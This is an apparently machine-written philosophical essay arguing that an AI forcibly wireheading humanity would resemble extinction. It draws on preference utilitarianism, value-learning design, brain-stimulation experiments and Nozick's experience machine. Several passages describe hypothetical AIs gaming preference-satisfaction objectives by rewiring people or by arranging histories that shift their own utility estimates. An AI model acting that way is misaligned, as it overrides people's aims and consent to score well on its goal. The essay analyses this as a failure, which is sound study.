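# Solving irrational human preferences by altering them: why forced wireheading is argued to be a form of human extinction

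## The argument and the ideas it uses

Forced wireheading means producing pleasure or satisfaction in people by acting directly on their brains without their consent. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), it is an example of how a machine could carry out an instruction such as "make people happy" or "give people what they want" and still produce a result that hardly anyone who gave the instruction would accept. Some people make the stronger claim that if a machine did this to everybody, it would be a form of human extinction, even if every human body stayed alive and healthy. The argument for this claim combines a puzzle about irrational preferences with a view about what makes a life worth living. No known text states the whole argument, and its steps come from different writers, most of whom were addressing other problems.

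### Ana's preferences

A hypothetical person, Ana, has won a week in one of three holiday cottages, A, B or C. She compares them two at a time on size, light and quiet, and prefers whichever wins on more counts. From best to worst, the cottages rank A, B, C for size; B, C, A for light; and C, A, B for quiet. So she prefers A to B (it is larger and quieter), B to C (larger and lighter), and C to A (lighter and quieter). A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides what a person chooses or endorses. None of Ana's preferences looks foolish on its own, but together they form a circle, so whichever cottage she chooses, she prefers another.

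A dealer can make money from these circular preferences. Suppose Ana holds the voucher for A, and each swap for a voucher she prefers is worth more than $1 to her. The dealer offers her C in exchange for A and $1, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. She then pays another $1 to swap C for B, which she prefers to C, and a third to swap B for A, which she prefers to B. Ana now has the voucher she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

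The money pump proves only that whatever Ana ends up with, she prefers something else. It does not prove that everyone with circular preferences goes broke, because Ana can refuse the first trade if she sees the whole round coming. She then keeps A but would still rather have C.

Ana also smokes, and she wishes she did not want cigarettes. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Giving her cigarettes does not fulfil the wish, and neither does taking them away, which makes her want them more than ever. Her habit also has something in common with the vouchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives self-destructive addiction as an example of a problem in which a series of choices serves a person badly, although each choice, taken alone, seems to serve that person perfectly well. One more cigarette does Ana almost no harm, and she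 has thought so about every cigarette for twenty years.

Both problems count as irrational preferences, meaning preferences that conflict with one another or choices that fail to serve what the person wants.

### What an AI could do about them

An AI given the job of satisfying Ana's preferences could try to infer what lies behind her errors. Her circular preferences come from a crude method: she counts wins and ignores how much each one matters to her. If Ana has complained about noise all her life and never about a small room, the AI has decent evidence that quiet matters most to her, and it books C.

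It could also work out what Ana would want if she knew more and had reflected longer (her extrapolated preferences). A better-informed Ana might instead choose B, or stay at home and give up smoking.

The AI could instead alter Ana. Alteration means changing what a person wants by direct intervention rather than by giving them reasons or information. The AI would remove her preferences about the cottages, her craving and her wish, and replace them with a single preference to stay in the chair where she happens to be sitting.

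Suppose the designers score the AI by the share of Ana's preferences that are satisfied. She has five, three about cottages and two about cigarettes. Whichever cottage she gets, one of the three is unsatisfied, and so is her wish not to have the craving while it lasts. The best available score is three out of five, with the cigarettes supplied, and even that counts a preference between two cottages as satisfied when she has neither of them. Inference and reflection do not raise the score by themselves. They identify which preferences the AI should act on but leave the others in Ana's head. She may well drop some of them once the AI explains the circle to her, and she may manage to quit, but that could take months and could fail. With the chair, the AI scores one out of one this afternoon. If the designers count satisfied preferences instead of measuring the share, the AI can install a thousand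 more of the same kind.

It matters that Ana's preferences are irrational. If they had been consistent, an AI with enough money and skill could have satisfied them all, and the only advantage of altering her would have been its lower cost. Because her preferences are circular, no amount of money or skill can bring the score to 100 per cent, so altering her scores higher than even serving her perfectly.

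The trick is older than the current worry about AI. In May 2007 a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, whether it would not be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. The target was preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, quoted the question and turned it into a problem of AI design. Let w be a complete history of the world, past and future, and let the AI maximise

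U(w) = the sum of the utilities of w according to all the people who exist in w.

The AI's actions help determine w, and therefore whose utilities go into the sum. Wei Dai saw two ways a superintelligent AI could exploit this. It could kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or it could persuade the living to be content with the universe as it is.

Hal Finney, commenting under the post, found persuasion less alarming. He thought there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade a human being, and noted that a long tradition of advice recommends learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Wei Dai answered that if such limits exist, the AI would modify people physically instead. That reply looks right given the formula, because U(w) does not distinguish a person who came to like the world through reflection from one whose brain an AI rewired to like it.

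An obvious fix is to count only the preferences that living people have when the AI makes its decision, so Ana's future love of the chair would not count. But this goal would change as people are born and die. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI able to modify itself would foresee this and freeze its goal at the preferences of the people alive at that moment, so one generation's preferences would determine the entire future. If the goal instead includes future preferences, forced wireheading can be justified by the preferences it creates. According to a footnote to the blog post *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, a person who now objects to wireheading may, after someone forces it on them, have an even stronger preference that the stimulation never stop.

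### Wireheading, value learning and welfare

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, defines wireheading as directly stimulating an agent's reward mechanism instead of having the agent achieve its goals in the world. It compares this to reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter that tracks how satisfied the agent is. The word goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains, and researchers also use it for an AI that tampers with its own reward signal. Here it refers to humans unless an AI is named.

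Ana in the chair fits the definition, since her satisfaction comes from what the AI did to her brain and nothing in her life has improved. But wireheading and alteration can occur separately. A weak electrode that left Ana cheerful and still set on cottage C would be wireheading without any change in her aims. The argument about extinction concerns interventions that both wirehead people and change their aims. Much confusion comes from treating every artificial pleasure as if it also erased everything else a person wanted.

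Why would anyone build a machine that does this? Nobody would need to intend it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, works through a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and then build an AI that produces as much of what the system recognises as it can. The cheapest way to do that is to manufacture huge numbers of small puppets that imitate happiness. Suppose the designers then insist on real humans. The AI drugs them. If the designers forbid drugs, the AI moves to the nearest route still open, such as manipulating the pleasure centres of the brain directly. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

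Soares takes the general explanation from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the remaining, free variables to extreme values, because doing so may help the objective a little and does not harm it. In Ana's case, the score depends on how well her wants match her situation, and her wants are one of the free variables.

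Forbidding one route after another leaves the goal as it was, so many researchers prefer value learning: designing an AI to find out what people want and to act on what it has found. Daniel Dewey proposed a formal version in 2011, which *Value learners & wireheading* summarises. The AI does not start with one fixed utility function. It spreads its confidence over many candidates and updates as evidence comes in. In symbols, it picks the action a with the highest value of

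Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h),

where h is a possible history of what the AI observes and does, P(h | a) is the chance that action a leads to that history, and P(u | h) is the confidence the AI would then have that u is the right utility function. A delivery drone built on these lines could start out unsure whether Ana wants her sandwich at home or at work, and let her diary settle it. This is much better than a fixed goal of happy faces. It also has a soft spot, and the spot is P(u | h). The AI's own actions help to bring about h. If the AI can arrange a history in which Ana sincerely asks for nothing except her chair, and its updating rule treats the request as good evidence, then the confidence moves to a utility function that a chair is enough to maximise.

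Whether any of this is bad for Ana depends on what welfare is, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, so the answer depends on how pleasant the chair is. Objective list theory holds that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, it is bad for Ana that she has no friends left and is learning nothing. Desire theory holds that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and its verdict is the least clear. Ana has everything she wants now but almost nothing she wanted yesterday, and the theory in its simplest form does not settle which day's desires count. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, reports strong intuitions for both hedonism and desire theory and leans towards satisfying idealised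 preferences.

### The five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Altering people satisfies a goal of satisfied preferences, often at less cost than changing the world to suit them.
2. A sweeping and lasting alteration removes a person's own aims and the ability to revise them.
3. Much of what matters in a human life depends on having such aims and being able to revise them.
4. If an AI alters everyone in this way, everything that depends on those aims and that ability comes to an end.
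5. An event that ends all of this is relevantly like extinction.

Therefore the forced wireheading of all humanity, where it alters people in this way, would be relevantly like extinction.

The conclusion does not depend on premise 1, which only gives a reason to expect forced wireheading. The other four premises explain why it is comparable to extinction. If someone proved that no AI will ever act like this, the argument would lose its practical relevance but would not be refuted.

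The other, more awkward feature is that the word "forced" appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises. If everyone on Earth chose wireheading freely, premises 2 to 5 would apply just as well. Under Wei Dai's post, a commenter called Blueberry asked what would be wrong with large parts of humanity choosing permanent pleasure, once someone had solved the health problems that come with a drug like heroin. ChristianKl replied that people choosing wireheading differ from a clever AI choosing it for them. That difference explains why forcing wireheading on people wrongs them, but not why the result would resemble extinction. Force matters to this argument because an AI that needs nobody's agreement can wirehead everyone, while free choice would probably leave many people out. Another commenter, mattnewport, observed that bookshops sell far more advice on resisting temptation than on being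 satisfied with being fat or poor, and took this as a sign that people who could edit their own preferences would mostly edit them away from wireheading. Book sales are weak evidence of how people would use brain surgery, but the guess is reasonable.

Premise 1 is the best supported of the five, at least for crude goals. DanielLC and Wei Dai state it directly, and Soares reaches a similar conclusion from a different goal. Two cases test the premise, one in which an AI forces heroin on a person and one in which an AI can change the values it is meant to serve. Its weak point is the phrase "a goal of satisfied preferences", because the premise might be false for a better goal. This is why it matters so much which preferences an AI should satisfy.

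The claim in premise 2, that alteration removes a person's aims and the ability to revise them, is partly factual. Experiments with brain stimulation in rats and patients bear on it, as does the imagined case of an AI that keeps humans alive but edits them. LauraABJ, also writing under Wei Dai's post, described a friend who, while addicted to heroin, knew he was failing out of school and wasting away but didn't care as long as there was more of the drug. His addiction fits premise 2, but he recovered. According to LauraABJ, this happened because he ran out of money and nearly died, his mother interfered, he took naltrexone (a drug that blocks the effect of opioids), and he spent time in an institution. Most of what restored his aims came from outside him, and much of it from people who did not share his addiction. If an AI had altered everyone, no unaltered person would be left to intervene.

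Both adjectives in premise 2 are also necessary. Blueberry suggested wireheading on a timer, a year on and a year off, which would let a person reconsider during each year off. Small changes of preference are also harmless, because people change what they want all the time, and often for the better. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor block the legitimate ones. A defender of the argument therefore has to object to changes that leave a person unable to change their preferences again, rather than to changed preferences as such.

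Hedonists reject premise 3. If only pleasure and pain matter, then aims matter only as a means to pleasure, and Ana has lost nothing in a sufficiently blissful chair. AISafety.info concedes this in a footnote to its remark that wireheading leaves out a lot of what makes life worth living. Soares supports the premise with a thesis from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the fragility of value, which holds that human values have many dimensions and that failure along just one, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all value. That would be more than enough for premise 3, but Soares assumes the thesis and leaves the case for it to others, so it provides little proof. Two thought experiments by philosophers test the premise better: Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies any experience on demand, and Derek Parfit's offer of a drug that creates a craving and then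 always meets it.

Premise 4 is almost simple arithmetic, but people born after the intervention would have aims of their own, and human life as it was could start again with them. For "comes to an end" to be true, the AI has to alter each new generation, prevent new births, or create only people who are easy to please from birth, as in Wei Dai's first scenario. An AI that maximises satisfied preferences has a reason to do one of these. Still, the premise describes a policy that someone or something keeps up for as long as there are people, and the case of the AI that edits the humans in its care partly tests whether such a policy is plausible.

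The argument relies on the idea of normative extinction, in which humanity or its successors survive but have lost something that made survival valuable. It does not require that wireheading kill the species. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, which examines the damage that freely available brain stimulation could do, rates the technology alone as very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, though it could contribute to a collapse, for instance by lowering fertility. The comparison with extinction is complicated by premise 3, which claims that *much* of what matters depends on people's aims. Ordinary extinction ends everything that matters in human life, including pleasure, whereas a wireheaded humanity would have a great deal of pleasure. The argument therefore has to show that losing much of what matters is "relevantly like" losing all of it. Someone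 who thinks that pleasure without aims is worth very little will find the difference small, but someone who thinks it is worth a lot could consider the wireheading of humanity a terrible loss and still not nearly as bad as ordinary extinction.

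## Brain stimulation in rats and patients

According to Premise 2, a sweeping and lasting alteration removes a person's own aims and the ability to revise them. Nobody has tried to do this to a whole population, but since the early 1950s researchers have put electrodes into the brains of rats and patients and observed what happened to their desire for things other than the stimulation.

### Rats that pressed for current

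James Olds discovered the effect by accident while working in the laboratory of the psychologist Donald Hebb at McGill University, where Peter Milner was a graduate student. According to a memoir of Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he placed a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst.

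In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever. Four of the rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front half of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, these four spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time responding while the lever delivered current, and 6 to 21 per cent after the experimenters turned the current off.

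*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the work that followed. In one early experiment, 76 electrodes sampled the middle and front of the rat brain roughly at random. Rats worked to get current at 36 of these points and avoided it at 11, so rewarding sites are not rare. When pressing the pedal delivered no current, a rat pressed it about five times an hour or less after the first hour. When pressing delivered current towards the back of the hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain that helps control hunger and other drives, a rat often pressed 5,000 times an hour.

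Olds at first suspected that the rats pressed the pedal out of some compulsion that came from being shut in a small box, rather than to get the current. So he put hungry rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end. They took over 100 seconds on average to reach it on the first run of the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the next three days. They had not yet received any current on those days, so they must have been running towards something they remembered. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. Olds raised the shock until the rat gave up. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to get the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to get a meal.

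Retellings usually go further. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that the rat lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and died early as a result. Olds's own results varied with the placement of the electrodes. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as they physically could. One kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate on waking. But rats with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, got tired of the current. One of them pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for an hour or the whole day.

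The rats also kept their ordinary drives. At some sites hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and one rat, at one strength of current, pressed three times as often when hungry. A castrated rat stopped pressing when its testosterone was low and started again after an injection of the hormone. At one site that rats would work to stimulate, the current made a rat eat almost 50 per cent more.

The claim about starvation has a source in a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy. They gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for current, and some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for current until they starved. The session was the rats' only chance to eat each day, so pressing for current took time away from feeding. The experiment shows that a rat can choose current over the food it needs to live, but not whether the same rat would have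 starved with food available day and night.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career arguing that a rat pressing 5,000 times an hour is not necessarily in ecstasy. He separates reward into liking, which is the pleasure of having something, and wanting, which is the pull towards getting it and can be strong even when the pleasure is slight.

A rat's face and body give some evidence of its pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids. Macmillan's *Reward*, a textbook chapter, explains that researchers squirt food into a rat's mouth and watch for these reactions. Rats with damage to a pathway that uses the chemical dopamine have little want for food and refuse to eat, but they still behave as though they like food when it is in their mouths.

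Stimulation seems to produce the reverse. A rat with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus will often eat a lot while the current is on. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether this happens because the food tastes better. The stimulated rats ate more, but their faces showed no more pleasure in the food than before and, if anything, more distaste.

This bears on lever pressing because the same electrodes cause both eating and pressing. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate under stimulation also pressed at a high rate for it. So an electrode can make a rat work hard for current and also make it eat food that it enjoys no more than usual. The evidence is indirect, since the faces were reactions to food, and the current might feel wonderful without changing how food tastes. But it removes the main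 reason for inferring bliss from behaviour.

The pressing rates also depended partly on the equipment. In Olds's box, one press gave at most half a second of current, even if the rat held the pedal down. At 5,000 presses an hour, a rat had current for at most 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, and it could get that much only by pressing rapidly. Olds attributed the differences in rate to the number of reward cells around the tip of the electrode. In an experiment by Stein and Ray (1959), whose results Purdue University Fort Wayne reproduces, rats could control the strength of the current. Each press on one lever made it slightly stronger, and each press on another made it slightly weaker. Over sessions of four and six hours, two rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range instead of continually raising it, though two rats are a small sample.

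Hedonists have the most reason to care about the difference between wanting something and enjoying it. They can approve of Ana's chair if sitting in it is blissful. But if the AI had increased only her wanting, she would cling to the chair and protest when anyone tried to move her, yet enjoy it about as much as any other chair. On a hedonist view, she would have been cheated, and an AI that judged her satisfaction by what she reached for would never detect this.

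### Heath's patients

The human cases have many faults, but they are useful because patients can describe what the stimulation feels like. The most famous cases come from the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University in New Orleans. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that about 100 patients were treated over three decades, beginning in 1950. Heath believed that people with schizophrenia might be ill because they could not feel pleasure, and he hoped to supply it by stimulating the septal area.

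*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) reports on two patients who operated their own stimulators, and its conclusion is that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Berridge made roughly the same point decades later, but the 1963 patients could say what they felt. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, hosted on HedWeb, the brain implant researcher José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a counter for 17 weeks. The man most often pressed the button that stimulated a point in the septal area. It made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came and he was often impatient and anxious. Someone who saw only the counter would have thought he was very happy. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

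Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes an attempt to change his sexual orientation. B-19 had epilepsy and had been repeatedly hospitalized for suicidal depression. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath gave him a button that stimulated his septal area, and he pressed it 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times in three sessions. He made the 1,500 presses in three hours, which is about one every seven seconds, a tenth of the rate of Olds's faster rats. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever Heath took the device away.

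A film of heterosexual sex repelled him before the operation, but such a film aroused him after the stimulation. Heath then paid a 21-year-old prostitute to have sex with the patient in the laboratory, with the wires still attached to the patient's head, and stimulated his brain during the encounter. Moan and Heath considered this a success with important implications for treatment.

Heath's experiment on B-19 is very poor evidence that an electrode can replace a preference. It had one patient and no control, and Heath judged the outcome he was hoping for. Current in the septal area was known to cause arousal, so B-19's arousal during stimulation is weak evidence of attraction to women. The psychiatrist Gregory Berns, quoted in a New York Review of Books review of a book on Heath, remarked that B-19 could probably have had sex with anything put in front of him under septal stimulation. Heath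 also said that B-19 stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but Scientific American mentions a later review that casts doubt on this. Valenstein, who had criticised the Tulane research as early as 1973, accused Heath of reading what he wanted into the data.

The ethics were worse. A suicidal man in custody cannot freely refuse a psychiatrist who offers to help him. Heath also had reason to know the operation was dangerous. Among his earliest patients, two died of brain abscesses and others had seizures and infections, as The New York Review of Books reports from Baumeister's research. He gave LSD and mescaline to patients with electrodes in their brains to study the psychosis that followed, with no expectation that it would help them. He also tested a supposed brainwashing drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades, according to The Independent's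 *The man who fried gay people’s brains*.

Even with better consent and safer surgery, Heath would still have needed a reason to change this preference. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that a gay man's misery can come from a society that makes him ashamed, and that Heath was wrong to locate the sickness in the patient's head. B-19's desire for men conflicted with other people's opinion of it, but it was not irrational. Heath's profession, however, supported his view. The American Psychiatric Association's 1968 manual listed homosexuality as a sexual deviation, so he could sincerely believe that he was curing a disorder. Any person or machine that took its idea of a healthy preference from the experts of the day could have believed the same.

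### The woman who asked her family to take it away

In a later case, doctors were treating pain and were not trying to change what the patient wanted. Portenoy et al. (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, describe a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays signals from the body to the rest of the brain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. She began running it continuously at 75 per cent of full strength, with short bursts at the maximum, and became strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm.

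*Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* reprints the doctors' account of what happened next. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She continued even when her heart raced, tampered with the device to increase the current, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. Over two years, along with the compulsion, she came to suffer from anxiety attacks, a feeling that she was unreal, bouts of drinking too much fluid, and almost complete inactivity. Even by hedonist standards, the stimulation did not give her a happy life.

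She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

That detail complicates premise 2, which treats losing one's aims and losing the ability to revise them as one event. This woman still wanted to stop, and for a while she acted on that wish by enlisting other people, but she could not keep to it. Her position was closer to Ana's with her cigarettes than to Ana's in the chair, where the AI has removed the wish to be different along with everything else.

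This patient may not be typical. She had been in severe pain for years, and the relief may have been part of the attraction. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar report from 2005, but most people with electrodes in their brains don't behave this way. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* argues instead that cases like hers understate the danger, because the electrodes reached only part of the reward system. That may be right, but it is a guess, since no one has yet tried an electrode that reaches more of it.

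### Changing a desire as treatment

Some patients want doctors to change their desires, and are better off when the treatment works. In deep brain stimulation, a battery under the skin sends regular electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. American regulators approved it in 1997 for the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Doctors have since tried it for depression, addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mixed results.

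Obsessive-compulsive disorder is like Ana's smoking in that patients feel a strong urge, in this case to wash or check things repeatedly, but usually wish it would go away. Weakening the urge is plainly an alteration, but it gives these patients something they want. The New York Review of Books describes Mr B, a 59-year-old Dutchman who had had the disorder for forty years and had not been helped by drugs or therapy. Surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system, and after about six weeks he could resist his compulsions better.

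Mr B also came to love the music of Johnny Cash. He had never cared much about music, and now he listened to nothing else. His interest in Cash vanished when the battery ran down and came back when someone restored the power. Nobody had given him a reason to like Cash, so this too was alteration, though accidental. It seems harmless, and he enjoyed it. His wife was glad that the compulsions had gone, but she found him tactless with strangers and unaware of how much he annoyed people, and said that he was not the man she had married.

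In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, the neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered stimulation for severe depression, takes roughly the view that treatment removes suffering while wireheading adds pleasure. She sees her task as bringing patients from minus ten up to zero, after which their lives are their own responsibility. Her first patient felt a sudden calm on the operating table and compared it to noticing the first shoots of spring. A later patient went home and waited for euphoria, and Mayberg had to tell her that none was coming. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, however, stimulates the reward system directly, because he thinks the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure. If he is right, a doctor can cure someone by adding pleasure, so adding pleasure isn't enough to distinguish wireheading from treatment.

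A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. After his battery needed replacing, he and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages. At one volt he rated his happiness at about 2 out of 10 and his anxiety at 8. At two volts the scores were 3 and 6. At four volts his happiness was 10, his anxiety was gone, and he had a huge smile. Five volts felt fantastic but a bit too much, and his anxiety jumped to 7. They settled on three volts, which left his happiness and anxiety more or less normal.

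The next day he asked for more stimulation because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. He and two colleagues published the case in 2012 and argued that doctors have no duty to raise stimulation beyond a therapeutic level because a patient asks, noting that patients do not set their own pacemakers. Lone Frank, who tells the story in Nautilus, replies that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

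Frank has a point. The man made his request at three volts, when he was close to his normal state and remembered what four volts had been like. He was not an addict demanding his device back, and few people could be better placed to judge. The doctors' stronger reasons were practical. They had no evidence that raising his happiness in this way would do him good in the long run, and the treatment was expensive. They did not think it was wrong in itself. Better evidence could remove these reasons for caution. After a while the patient stopped coming to his check-ups.

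Leentjens and colleagues described a harder choice in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. Their patient, a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease, could move well with his stimulator on, but it made him manic. He ran up large debts, and drugs did not control the mania. With the stimulator off he was lucid but bedridden, and the doctors found no setting that let him move well without mania. They turned the stimulator off so that he could decide competently. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than have it off and live in a nursing home.

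### Cure and replacement

These cases suggest four signs that a treatment is curing a patient rather than replacing the patient's desires with others: the patient consents, the change is reversible, its target is narrow, and the patient can still judge the result. Few of the real cases have all four, and the ways they fall short show how much each one matters.

Mr B chose his operation after decades of illness. B-19 also agreed, but he was under arrest and in despair, so agreeing is clearly not enough for valid consent. The Parkinson's patient's consent was about as good as anyone could give, and he consented to a state in which he would no longer be competent to consent to anything. A defender of alteration can fairly cite him to show that a sane person may value being able to walk more than a clear mind.

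The main strength of electrodes is that their effects can be reversed. Mr B's taste for Johnny Cash disappeared when the current stopped, and so did the calm that Mayberg's first patient felt. But someone has to be willing to turn the current off. Heath took the button away from B-19, who objected, and the woman with the thalamic electrode got help because her family pressed her to seek it.

Her case also shows that how narrow a treatment is has to be judged by its effects. Her doctors aimed at pain, a narrow target, but using the electrode came to dominate her days. Mr B's electrodes were in a region tied to reward in general, yet most of his life stayed the same.

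The ability to judge the result matters most, because it allows a patient to ask for a lower setting or to have the device removed. The man who wanted four volts had this ability, whatever one thinks of his request. The Parkinson's patient lost it when the stimulation was turned on. The woman in pain kept it but could not act on her judgment, so the standard should also require enough self-control to do so, or other people who will help.

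Three of the marks correspond to the wording of premise 2. A reversible change is not lasting, a narrow one is not sweeping, and a patient who can judge the result and act on that judgement can still revise their aims. Consent has no counterpart in the premise, which fits the earlier observation that force explains why wireheading wrongs people but not why it resembles extinction. The rat and patient cases partly support the premise. Stimulating the right part of the brain can displace a creature's other pursuits, sometimes even eating, and can override a person's sincere wish to stop. But in none of these cases did stimulation permanently erase someone's aims. To do that with electrodes, an AI would have to keep the current on and ensure that nobody was left who would turn it off.

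## Nozick's experience machine

Suppose an AI made Ana permanently blissful and left her with no aims beyond her chair, which no electrode has yet done to anyone. According to premise 3, she would have lost much of what matters in a human life. Hedonists disagree, and the best-known argument against them is a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick.

### The machine and three reasons to refuse it

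In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you are really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While you are inside, you think it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and in a 1989 version he asks about plugging in for the rest of your life.

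Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the machine's tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And many want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can construct.

Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine could first make you the sort of person you would like to be. He thinks nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine, so something else must be missing too. A result machine could bring about in the world whatever you would have brought about. He is most disturbed that these devices live our lives for us.

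Nozick also calls plugging in "a kind of suicide", which is the closest he comes to the claim about extinction, since everyone plugging in would then seem to be a kind of extinction. But he calls it suicide because he thinks the person in the tank has no character, which is doubtful. A brave woman is still brave when she is asleep, and someone who chooses new experiences every two years reveals a good deal about his character through those choices.

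Taking the phrase literally causes a different problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the philosopher Ben Bramble's worry that the machine might have to replace the user's consciousness with a different one to make the illusion convincing. In that case plugging in would kill the user, and a hedonist would have an excellent reason to refuse. The thought experiment therefore works against hedonism only if the user survives.

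### A false life and a bare feeling

The machine gives its user the illusion of a varied life, while an electrode produces only a feeling. The machine's user still wants to write a novel and believes he is writing one, so he keeps his aims but does not fulfil them. Ana has lost her old aims, and the chair fulfils the only one she has left.

The complaint that the machine deceives people therefore doesn't apply to Ana. In 1989 Nozick described a person whose friends only pretend to admire his work, whose partner is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him, though he never finds out. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, however happy it felt. Ana, however, correctly believes that she is sitting in a chair. If false belief were the only thing wrong with the machine, she would be better off than the people in the tanks. But the complaints that they do nothing and are hardly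 any sort of person also apply to her, and in both respects she seems worse off than they are.

For most people, then, the experience machine should be more tempting than pure pleasure alone, because it at least provides the experience of love and work. In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked about a "universal pure pleasure machine" that gives every sentient being a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this a good future that we should desire to achieve. Of these surveys, hers comes closest to describing a wireheaded humanity, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people may have found the machine boring or disgusting, or may have answered a moral question instead of one about welfare. Someone could think the high would be good for each person who had it and still not want it to be the future of the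 world.

### Why Nozick makes an offer

In Nozick's thought experiment, people are offered the machine. In the 1989 version, the offer comes from friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy, and Nozick does not object to a short visit. In the film *The Matrix*, by contrast, machines have defeated humanity in a war and enslaved people inside a simulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against using the film to understand Nozick, because viewers object to the slavery as well as to the illusion.

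The same caution applies to forced wireheading. Someone horrified by an AI that seizes people and wires up their brains may be reacting to the seizure, so their horror is poor evidence for premise 3. Offering wireheading instead of forcing it removes the coercion and leaves only the question of whether the resulting life is good.

Hedonists don't have to approve of forced entry, since they can still believe people have a right to refuse what is good for them. Force also removes the chance to leave. Nozick's customer comes out every two years and could decide to stay out, which Ana will never do.

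### From refusal to value

The argument against hedonism has three steps.

1. Most people would refuse the machine, although it would give them more pleasure than ordinary life.
2. The best explanation is that they value something besides pleasure for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that something besides pleasure really is good for people.

This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, so a better explanation can defeat it. Similarly, most people value wealth, but that doesn't prove that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake.

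For decades most philosophers thought nobody would find a better explanation, and most still say they would refuse to enter the machine. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* (2020), 77 per cent of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter it and 13 per cent said they would.

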